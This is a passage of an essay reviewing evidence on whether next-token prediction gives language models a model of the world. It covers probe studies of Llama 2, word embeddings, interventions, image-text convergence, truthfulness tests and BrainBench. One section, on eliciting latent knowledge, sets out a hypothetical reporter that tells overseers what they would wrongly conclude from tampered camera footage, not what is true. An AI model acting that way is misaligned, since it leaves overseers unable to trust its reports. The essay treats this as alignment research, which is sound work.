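Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect of wording when they trained language models further on family relations. The models inferred almost none of the missing facts about grandparents from sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but got 73% of them right when trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions used the same facts and the same objective, next-token prediction, so what a model can infer may depend on how people write the facts down.

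Teoh and colleagues kept next-token prediction but added another objective, which they call NextLat. The network must also learn internal states from which a small second network can predict its next internal state, given the next token. They prove that a network that does both perfectly has a belief state at every step. Next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee this in a transformer. They compared the methods on the taxi data:

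| Training objective | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours | Score on equivalent routes | Effective dimensions of the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| Several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 52.7 |

All three networks chose a legal next turn 100% of the time on familiar kinds of ride, so that test couldn't distinguish between them. Predicting several tokens ahead accounts for much of the improvement, but it can also introduce errors. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* by training a simple model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D, which never occurred in the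 data. They reduced such shortcuts by requiring the model's forecasts to match the internal states it later reached.

Transformers with a suitable design can sometimes recover a world's rules exactly. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on sequences of actions in simple planning problems, where each action has preconditions and effects. They extracted explicit rules from the trained networks that ordinary planning software could use for new starting points and goals. A transformer whose attention favored the most recent relevant action also generalized to long sequences, while those with standard attention didn't. The first design suits worlds in which the latest action to affect something determines its condition. The training data also included sequences marked as impossible, which ordinary text rarely provides.

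So far, the benefits for language have been small. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The better version of NextLat raised average accuracy on standard language tests from 58.82% to 59.21%. Its next-token loss was about 0.05 bits higher than with ordinary training, so a developer who looked only at that loss would have chosen the ordinary model.

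## Places, dates and other facts found inside language models

Researchers can test whether a language model trained on web pages and books contains some of the facts behind that text by checking it against independent sources. For example, they can use an atlas to check the latitude of Lima or an encyclopedia to check the year of Dante's death.

### A map inside Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as cities, lakes and cathedrals, and of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. Four more datasets covered places in the United States, places in New York City, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through Meta's Llama 2 base models and recorded the activity at its last token.

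In the version with 7 billion parameters, that activity is a list of 4,096 numbers, a₁ to a₄₀₉₆. A linear probe for latitude is a weighted sum of them:

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

The researchers fitted the probe's weights on most of the places, then applied the probe to the rest. Suppose Lima is one of the remaining places and the probe correctly gives its latitude as roughly 12 degrees south. The model's activity must then contain something that separates Lima from places at other latitudes, because that activity is the probe's only input.

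On these unseen places, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 for the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.91 for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. The scores for year of death were 0.79 and 0.84. More flexible probes did hardly any better. For places in New York City, the R² was only 0.36 even with the largest model. Most of the places in that dataset are obscure, so the result fits the idea that a model of limited size leaves out facts that few texts mention.

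Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference. The information was already present without the question, as expected of a predictor that has to handle many possible continuations.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", but did not claim to have found a causal model of how the world changes. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about their results but sharply disagreed with their argument, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

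A more specific problem, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves, is that the activity might indicate only which country a place is in. The probe could still learn from other Peruvian places that "Peru" means about 10 degrees south, and so get Lima's latitude nearly right. The coordinates would then come from the probe's training, even though the model represented only each place's country.

To check whether the model, rather than the probes, had learned the geography, the researchers trained probes with one whole country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own was. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the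 wrong absolute position. The researchers called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geography, which seems fair.

### The same map from word counts

Three years later, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis of places and historical figures without a language model. He used static word embeddings, which give each word one list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence, computed from the words it occurs with in a large body of text. For a name such as "Caspian Sea", he averaged the 300-number lists for its words and trained the same kind of probe on the result.

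Three widely used sets of word embeddings predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Probes on Llama 2 7B reached 0.87 and 0.78. The language model was clearly better, but averaged word embeddings still reached more than half its R² on both.

Averaging can't distinguish two places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried embeddings that have a separate list of numbers for each Wikipedia article. Each list is computed from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers only the places and people that have such a list.

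| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Embedding of the Wikipedia article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article embeddings match Pythia's R² on coordinates and come within the margin of error of Llama 2 on year of death. The comparison favors the embeddings, because someone has already identified the right Lima, whereas Llama 2 has to infer it from the name. The embeddings also come from Wikipedia, as do the place names. Barenholtz treats them as an existence proof that fixed word associations can produce most of the probe's success. This leaves open whether Llama 2 succeeds in the same way. Llama 2's median location error is also much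 smaller, at about a third of the embeddings' error.

He also looked for words that could account for the signal. The embeddings of eastern place names were closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western place names were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. Southern place names were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue".

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts should contain maps and calendars at all. Embedding methods start from a score for each pair of words, which is approximately

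score(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is how often the two words occur near each other, and P(i) × P(j) is how often they would by chance. The method then assigns each word a list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the products gives roughly the pair's score.

Suppose that each season's name has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. (The scores are invented.) These lists fit exactly:

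spring = (1, 0), summer = (0, 1), autumn = (−1, 0), winter = (0, −1)

For spring and autumn, for example, 1 × −1 + 0 × 0 = −1. Plotted on a graph, the four seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the calculation used only word counts.

Karkada and colleagues prove that such circles appear whenever the score depends only on the interval between two points in a cycle. They found the predicted shape for the months of the year, both in embeddings computed from Wikipedia and inside a large language model. Their theory also implies that if the score for two places depends on the distance between them, a linear probe can recover their coordinates. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those that relate musical chords, which it uses to recover the circle of fifths.

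The researchers then deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle remained. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. A text that mentions snow is more likely to mention January and less likely to mention July, even when no sentence contains both months.

This makes it hard to treat "mere statistics" and "information about the world" as alternatives. The counts follow the calendar because the seasons affected what people wrote. Places in one region share weather, languages and institutions, so a place's location helps to predict the words around its name even when the text doesn't give the location, as premise 2 says. The probes confirm the weak reading for geography and history. But a table of word counts passes the same test, and nobody would say that the table uses a map to predict anything. Decoding a fact from a model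 therefore can't establish the middle reading, which requires the model to use that information.

### Inside a country, inside a century

A map should show where places are within a country, such as Lyon being south of Paris. Predictions can have a high R² without placing cities correctly within countries, because most of the variation in the data is between countries. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Using only the century to predict when a person died gives an R² that rounds to 1.00.

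He therefore subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true positions, and measured the correlation between what was left. Predictions that identified only the country would score zero. Llama 2 7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. For people within the same century, Llama 2 scored only 0.12. On this evidence, the language model's advantage came mostly from predicting the right country or century.

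But the test probably understates how much information Llama 2 has about where places lie within their countries. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by getting countries right, and telling Paris from Lyon reduces it only a little. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activity that was predictable from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. After he also removed what was predictable from the static embeddings, they were still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama 2 had a fair amount of this information, and most of it was not in these embeddings. Richer word associations might still explain how the model got it.

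No method did well on a continent left out of the probe's training data. Llama 2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than giving every place the average position. This is a very hard test for a linear probe, however. Without the Americas, the training data contains almost no longitudes that far west, and the probe's weights may not extend correctly to those places. For whole periods of history left out of the training data, Llama 2's R² was 0.19, while the static embeddings all scored below zero.

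Barenholtz compares only what a probe can read, and the largest language model he tested was Llama 2 7B. He explicitly leaves aside causal and behavioral evidence, such as the edits that changed Othello-GPT's moves, and he does not conclude that language models lack models of the world.

### Changing an internal value

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses such facts, by editing a single neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They prompted the model with a work's title and artist followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at a series of values. The decade the model predicted changed in all three examples they show, a song, a film and a book.

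They also set other neurons to zero to see which predictions got worse. For one neuron that tracked location, the prediction that worsened most was the word "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes there. These experiments test the middle reading more directly than any R² does, but they cover few neurons. The date neuron could be doing little more than influencing which digit follows "19".

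A language model should continue "In 1850, there" in the past tense and "In 3000, there" in the future tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that a small part of the model's activity carries the year's effect on tense. The researchers found this part by swapping it between prompts with different years. But in early layers, swaps also worked more than 90% of the time when the number came from a prompt in which it wasn't a year. The paper takes this as a sign that the same part is used for four-digit numbers in general. So the model does use this part to choose a tense, but the part may represent a number that looks like 1850 more than it represents a time.

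Some facts depend on the date, such as which club a footballer plays for. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the year, so any difference in the model's activity must come from the date. In the four models it examines, the year enters the computation at two points. The study kept a fact only if a model gave the right answer for at least two years in which the answers differed, so its findings describe successful recall.

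Experiments on the positions of objects come closest to changing a scene inside a model, such as by moving a glass from the floor back to the table. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers found a three-dimensional part of a model's activity that matched the positions of objects in a described scene. Pushing the activity along one of its axes changed the model's answer to "above" in all 100 cases. However, they applied the push at the final token, just before the answer, so it may have favored the word "above" without moving anything in an internal scene.

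*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) gives better evidence on this point. It describes an experiment in which models followed a spatial program step by step while activity partway through the network was replaced with activity for a different position. The outputs shifted towards the path from the new position. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and slight in the last layers, whereas an intervention that merely promoted an answer word should have had the reverse pattern. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and 14.5% on the programs, while removing unrelated features had a negligible effect. The middle reading looks right for these tasks. But at least one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had further training after the prediction stage, so next-token prediction alone may not explain the results.

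An intervention that works in one setting can also fail in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activity that biased it towards answering "yes" in simple contexts. For questions about chakras, pushing along this direction had one effect in an empty context and the opposite effect after a long conversation.

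A more demanding test would change one value and check many consequences. If a model uses a map, shifting its internal value for a town's latitude 30 degrees north should change its predictions about the town's climate, June daylight hours and neighboring cities in ways that are consistent with one another. A value that controlled only a single word couldn't produce all these changes. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date differs from what their names suggest. A story that moves Lisbon to the Arctic would be one example. The model's predictions should follow the story's geography, even though the words that usually appear near "Lisbon" relate to Portugal.

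### Comparing text models with image models

Another line of evidence comes from comparing language models with image models. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog on a beach" are both effects of the same scene. If one network learns only from images and another only from text, and the two organize things similarly, the most likely explanation is that both have picked up the structure of what the images and text are about. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging in this way on a shared statistical model of reality.

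One study compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten other pictures that an image model represents most similarly. For the picture's caption, it found the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of these neighbors that match. Language models with a lower loss had higher scores, as one would expect if good prediction is linked to a model of the world.

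The highest score was only 0.16, so an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbors matched. About 0.1 would match by chance, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues left open whether it counts as strong.

They also offered a theoretical reason for the agreement, based on the same pairwise scores as word embeddings. In an idealized world where every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, things co-occur equally often in images and in text. A method that learns only from co-occurrence therefore learns the same representation from both. The proof applies only roughly to real data, because real captions omit most of the picture and no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this, agreement was higher when captions were longer and more detailed.

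Later tests have mostly narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real relationship. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. When the researchers estimated these effects by shuffling the paired items and corrected for them, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

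Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned how much shared neighbors reveal about the similarity between models. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest match for a car may be any other car, because the collection has nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With that many pictures, an image model's nearest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. The score held steady when they let the number of neighbors grow with the collection. They concluded that the models form similar broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently, and that this difference remains with stronger language models.

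There is some evidence on the other side. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) allowed for several captions per image and several images per caption, and reports that the models' agreement reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that among newer models, more capable language models still agree more with vision models if the captions are clean and informative. With detailed captions written by people, agreement rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models that both work on images or both on text. Agreement had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge exam, but no significant correlation with scores in mathematics. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbors, however, so their results don't answer the objection that such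 a small collection reveals only broad categories.

Even if two networks' representations agreed perfectly, the agreement wouldn't show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes this as a version of an old philosophical problem, the disjunction problem. An internal state that responds to dogs and some foxes might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox". Comparing neighbors in the two networks can't settle which, because both networks could have the same state. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses the state in a task, which again calls for interventions.

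Next-token prediction may not be an especially good way to bring text models into agreement with vision models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the internal representation of one view of something from another view, rather than exact tokens. It proves that, if images and text depict one world and the training pairs relate the same states of it, separately trained networks of this type reach the same representation up to a rotation. A text network of this type with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than did language models 660 times its size, which had trained on more than 100 times as much text.

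## Whether the model learns the world or what people believe about it

The argument that predicting text requires a world model starts from the premise that the world affects text through the people who write it. The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton doubts that language models learn about the world this way. In September 2025, Patel suggested to him in *Richard Sutton* that emulating trillions of tokens of internet text takes a world model. Sutton disagreed, saying that language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but can't predict what will happen, as a real world model would. In his view, they copy people who have a model of the world but don't have one themselves.

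Sutton also said that language models have no ground truth. Someone who predicts an event can see what happens and learn from the difference, but a chatbot that says the wrong thing gets no signal about what would have been right. Patel replied that next-token prediction works this way, since training adjusts the model whenever the next token differs from its prediction. Sutton answered that the next token is only what the model should say, "not what the world will give them in response to what they do".

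Patel seems right that base models have a ground truth, but it consists of text. If a writer misreports what happened, training pushes the model to predict the mistake. A model learning from a fixed body of text also can't try something and see the result, which Sutton regards as the basis of knowledge, although the text does contain many reports by people who tried things.

One reply is that brains don't predict the world directly either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a brain acquires its world model by predicting sense data, and that the best way to predict the sight, sound and pain of a tiger attack is to know about tigers. So a predictor can learn about something it never receives directly. But unlike the light reflected from a tiger, a sentence about a tiger depends on what someone thinks about tigers.

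### From a fact to a belief to a sentence

Sutton's objection doesn't refute premise 1, which only makes the world one of the causes of text. It raises the question of how much information about the world gets past the writers. We can treat the process as a chain that runs from the world to a writer's belief, and from the belief to the text. Let w be a fact, b what the writer believes about it, and t the next token. If the fact affects the wording only through the belief, then

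P(t | b, w) = P(t | b)

A predictor that already has the belief gains nothing from the fact. In practice it has to infer the belief, and the fact can help with that, but only as far as people's beliefs follow the facts. Information theory states the limit as

I(w; t) ≤ I(w; b)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one quantity saves in predicting the other. The text can't carry more information about the fact than the writer's belief does.

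Where belief and fact differ, a model gets a lower loss by predicting the belief. Some old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glassmakers used to produce uneven sheets. Many people think the cause is that glass slowly flows, but at room temperature it doesn't flow noticeably even over centuries. Suppose that after "Old windows are thicker at the bottom because the glass", 70% of writers continue with the myth and 30% with the correct explanation. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits on this choice. A model that gives it only 0.01, because it is false, has an average loss of 4.66 bits.

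A better predictor would assign the myth a lower probability on a glass museum's website than on an anonymous forum, so it has to distinguish between kinds of writers. But it can predict these sentences without representing which of the two explanations is correct.

A text that defends an obsolete scientific theory can also contain evidence for the true one. Many 18th-century chemists believed that a metal heated in air until it crumbles to powder gives off a substance called phlogiston. A model that predicts text well has to predict "phlogiston" in their treatises and "oxygen" in modern textbooks. But some of those chemists also weighed their samples and reported that the powder was heavier than the metal. The extra weight came from oxygen, an element they didn't know about, which had combined with the metal.

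The events in a novel come from the author's imagination. If a wizard lets go of a glass and it hangs in the air, a model that always predicts that dropped objects fall will do badly. But most ordinary physics still applies, so the wizard's tea spills when he knocks over the cup. To predict fiction well, a model would need to represent the usual regularities and keep track of which ones the author has suspended.

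### When the writer has looked

Sutton contrasts what people say with what happens, but people often write down what has just happened, like the student who timed the steel ball. Their reports can contradict what they expected. A climber who boils water near the top of Mont Blanc may expect it to boil at 100°C, as at sea level, but the air pressure is lower, so her thermometer shows about 85°C, and she writes that down. Predicting the number she writes means predicting the temperature at which the water boiled.

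Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues make a more general version of this reply in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They argue that a capable language model needs to model the world around an author as well as the author, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They don't expect the model to simulate the world perfectly. It would probably represent an author's immediate environment in more detail than distant things, since adding detail about distant things improves its predictions less and less.

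This reply shows that predicting people and predicting events are sometimes the same task. But as with the bottle in the freezer, a model might make the prediction using associations it learned from similar reports.

A second reply is that writers make different mistakes, so the facts may be the simplest explanation of what they agree on. Suppose 100 climbers measure the same boiling point with thermometers that are typically two degrees off, some too high and some too low. The errors mostly cancel, so the average is typically only 0.2 degrees off. A model that stores the true temperature and the usual spread of errors can predict a new reading about as well as possible, without storing anything about the individual climbers.

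Now suppose all the thermometers come from a faulty batch that reads three degrees high. The average of a million readings is still three degrees too high, so the most useful number to store for predicting them is the wrong temperature. The myth about glass is a similar shared error. Its believers mostly learned it from one another rather than by examining windows independently, so their agreement is poor evidence that it is true.

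Such a myth is worth storing in a model with limited space because it helps predict many pages. If the model already has a compact account of how solids behave, the correct explanation may be worth storing too, since it would take little additional space. Otherwise the model may learn only the myth.

The content of some text doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand. A weather station's log records how much rain its gauge collected, whatever forecasters expected. The results sections of papers, which Yudkowsky used as an example, are partly like this too. A model trained on such text has to predict what instruments measured in the world.

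A rain gauge can clog with leaves, so a perfect predictor of its log would have to account for the instrument's faults as well as the rain. Much of tomorrow's rainfall can't be predicted from earlier readings anyway. Results sections are less independent of belief than logs, because scientists choose which experiments to run, how to analyze them and which results to publish. Developers also filter training data, so a model may encounter few logs. This reply identifies a way for facts to enter text without passing through shared errors, but it doesn't establish how much information enters that way.

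### Training text as many cameras

Hubinger and colleagues combine these cases by comparing the training data to footage from cameras pointed at the world. They use "camera" to mean any process that turns the world into data. For a language model, this process includes how events reach the internet, the software that collects and filters web pages, and the division of the text into tokens.

To predict the footage, a model needs some representation of both the world and the camera. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network of hidden states that stand for aspects of the world, only some of which affect what the camera records. We can then treat a writer's false belief as a distortion in the camera's lens. The distortion is slight for the climber's report and severe for the myth about glass, but a model could use the same representation of the world to predict both.

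A prompt then works as a new observation. The model infers which states of the world would make that observation likely, and predicts what else the cameras would record in such a world. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday.

A model's inferences also depend on the information it already has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

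A user who wants the truth from such a model can therefore give it only observations, not facts. Writing "New York Times" above an article doesn't make it an article from that newspaper, and a model may allow for the possibility that someone else wrote the heading. Similarly, "The following account is true" is evidence only that someone wrote those words, which also appear above many false accounts.

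Hubinger and colleagues present the camera picture as one possibility among others, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb, and say it plausibly describes current models. But the picture can accommodate almost any output. If a model repeats the myth about glass, we can attribute the answer to its model of the camera, and if it gives the correct explanation, we can attribute that to its model of the world. So we can't confirm the picture by checking whether a model's statements are true.

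### A model of the facts and a model of the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyzes a hypothetical case in which two very different programs give the same answers. A camera films a diamond in a vault, and a predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible action by the vault's security system. But a thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. A perfect forecast of the footage would then wrongly suggest that the diamond was safe.

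The researchers would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is really there. They could train a second component, called a reporter, on questions that people have answered after watching footage. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers:

- A direct translator uses the predictor's information about what is where in the vault and converts it into an answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

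As long as people judge the training examples correctly, the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss. But if a thief steals the diamond and fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who supplied the training answers made mistakes, training would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

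The report concerns a reporter trained on human answers. It assumes that the predictor already represents what is going on, so it doesn't establish what next-token prediction produces. But a similar ambiguity arises for ordinary text, because most of the answers in it come from people. A language model could represent the facts and then work out how people would describe or misjudge them, or it could represent only people's judgments. Where people are right, nobody could tell from the model's predictions which it was doing.

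Ordinary text has an advantage over the reporter's training data because it includes corrections of some mistakes that people later discover. A newspaper may describe the diamond as safe on Monday and report on Friday that it had been missing for a month. A predictor that represented only Monday's opinion would have a higher loss on Friday's article than one that had detected something odd in the footage. Text provides no such correction for errors that nobody discovers.

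In his comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to predict what a human would say" or "via predicting" it. In the first case, the model might work out that the water in a bottle froze and use this to predict what the bottle's owner writes. In the second, it copies a person's reasoning, and its conclusion is correct for the same reasons the person's would be.

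He expected a near-optimal model to predict people by being smart, and to have little use for copying their steps. For models far from that limit, he considered the question empirical, partly because models also know things tacitly about news stories that people don't.

This distinction matters most where people are wrong. Yudkowsky compared a predictor to an actress who can portray a person's errors without being as error-prone as that person. Jan Kulveit replied that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that leads to it. For example, people hear that glass is really a liquid, remember that liquids flow, and conclude that old panes must have sagged. A model could predict this myth by reproducing these steps, without separately representing the truth.

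Other commenters discussed whether predicting people's choices limits a model to their level of skill. One, titotal, imagined a model trained only on human chess games and expected it to learn how people play and lose badly to a chess engine. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when the prompt named its side as the winner. Since the rules of chess determine who won, the named result gives the model information that doesn't depend on what the players believed about their moves. Titotal answered that this would still be pattern matching on human games, and nobody in the discussion had tested it.

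### Repeating common mistakes

One way to separate facts from beliefs is to ask questions that people often get wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 of them for *TruthfulQA* (2021), including one about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, which many people wrongly think causes arthritis. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt designed to encourage truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

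Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones on these questions, but did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form. We would expect this because people's beliefs shape what they write, so a model that predicts text better also predicts popular mistakes better. However, the researchers had tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it consistently answered correctly, which made its results look worse. The wording of the prompt also affected how truthful the answers were, which fits the idea that a base model has information about several kinds of writers and answers as whichever kind the prompt suggests.

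OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base GPT-4 model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. The large improvement came after further training on people's ratings of its answers. So the base model was much better at predicting text but not much more truthful in its answers, although it may have had the correct information and not used it. Training on ratings also raises the human simulator problem again, because people can reward only what they judge to be true. TruthfulQA's questions have been public since 2021, so current models' high scores may partly reflect exposure to the answers.

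### Looking for truth inside a model

If a base model represents the truth of a statement separately from what people say about it, a probe might find that representation. Marks and Tegmark looked for it in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They ran simple statements, such as claims that a city is in a particular country, through Llama 2 models. Linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones on one topic often worked on other topics too. Shifting the model's activations along a direction found with these probes could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so the model used whatever that direction represented.

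In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann reported serious failures in earlier truth probes. Probes trained on plain statements generalized badly to versions containing "not". A probe that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject "Paris is not in France", and one that doesn't has probably picked up something other than truth, such as whether the names belong together.

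They also criticized a method that requires no labels. It searches for a value that flips when a statement is negated, as truth does. But other properties behave in almost the same way. If most people believe that Paris is in France, they don't believe that it isn't, so the method might find what people believe instead of what is true.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their results can't separate truth from common belief, because they used uncontroversial statements. For example, nearly everyone who writes about the location of Tokyo gets it right. Their probes therefore had the same limitation as a reporter trained only on cases that people judge correctly.

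Researchers could learn more by training a probe on uncontroversial statements and applying it to popular misconceptions, such as the one about old windows. If the probe classified the misconception as false, it would be detecting something other than majority opinion. It might still be detecting what experts believe, because the correct explanation also appears in text. To rule this out, researchers would need a fact that none of the writers knew. For example, they could train a model only on texts from before the discovery of oxygen and look for any internal state that accounts for the weight metals gain when heated in air.

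### Picking the real result of an experiment

New experiments come close to providing such facts, because nobody knows their results beforehand. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each one, neuroscientists wrote a version with the same background and methods but a different result, for instance by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or exchanging the roles of two brain regions. The task, called BrainBench, was to pick the real abstract.

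The researchers measured each language model's perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token, on both versions of an abstract instead of asking it questions. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the test directly measures next-token prediction. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, and answers from the most expert fifth for each abstract were right 66.2% of the time.

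On BrainBench, base models did about three percentage points better than versions trained further for conversation. This makes BrainBench rare among tests of its kind, because the result doesn't depend on training after the prediction stage.

A model could score well by choosing the more natural wording, regardless of the experiment. To test this, the researchers showed the models only the sentences that contained the altered results. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models must have used other information in the abstract. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the surrounding sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield, which means general neuroscience context wasn't enough.

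The models might instead have memorized the real abstracts. To test this, the researchers compared each passage's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it, since text that is hard to compress but has a low perplexity has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. This is weak evidence, however, because in models whose training data is public, this comparison gave similar values for scientific articles inside and outside the training data. The researchers also checked abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in advance, and the models did no better on them.

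The third check is the most convincing. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), Luo, Ramscar and Love trained models from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, so the 2023 abstracts couldn't have been in the data. A model with 124 million parameters matched the human experts, and one with 774 million surpassed them.

These results count against a simple version of Sutton's claim. In a narrow sense, the models predicted what happened in experiments, and they did it better than experts who write the kind of text the models learned from. The models also weren't reproducing the experts' judgments. How difficult an abstract was for the models correlated at only 0.15 with how difficult it was for the experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

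But researchers write an abstract's background section after they have the results, and may emphasize whatever makes those results seem natural. The people who altered the abstracts tried to remove such clues, and the experts read the same text, but a language model may be better at detecting subtle ones. Even without any clues, the models were choosing between two results based on patterns in what neuroscientists publish. They may have learned which findings usually accompany which methods without having anything like a model of a brain.

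Luo, Ramscar and Love give some reason to take that possibility seriously. They trained a second set of models on the same papers with every character in reverse order. These models had higher perplexity than the ordinary ones but did at least as well on BrainBench. Their success makes it unlikely that they were following a scientist's reasoning from premises to conclusion, since they had always processed the conclusion first. On Christiano's question, this counts against the idea that the models got their answers by simulating human thought. The researchers concluded that transformers can extract predictive patterns from any sufficiently structured input, which supports the weak reading of "models the world" but doesn't settle the other two.

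### Forecasts by finished systems

More recent studies test larger systems on later events, but these systems are much further from base models. Most have had extensive training after the prediction stage, and some can search the web. Researchers also have to make sure the outcomes weren't in the training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) does this by keeping only forecasting questions settled at least 30 days after a model's documented cutoff date.

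Some successful forecasts by language models are not about the physical world. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of an experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The experiment measured how people respond, so the task required a good model of people. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.78 for GPT-5 with web search, but on 79 newly published test scores of language models.

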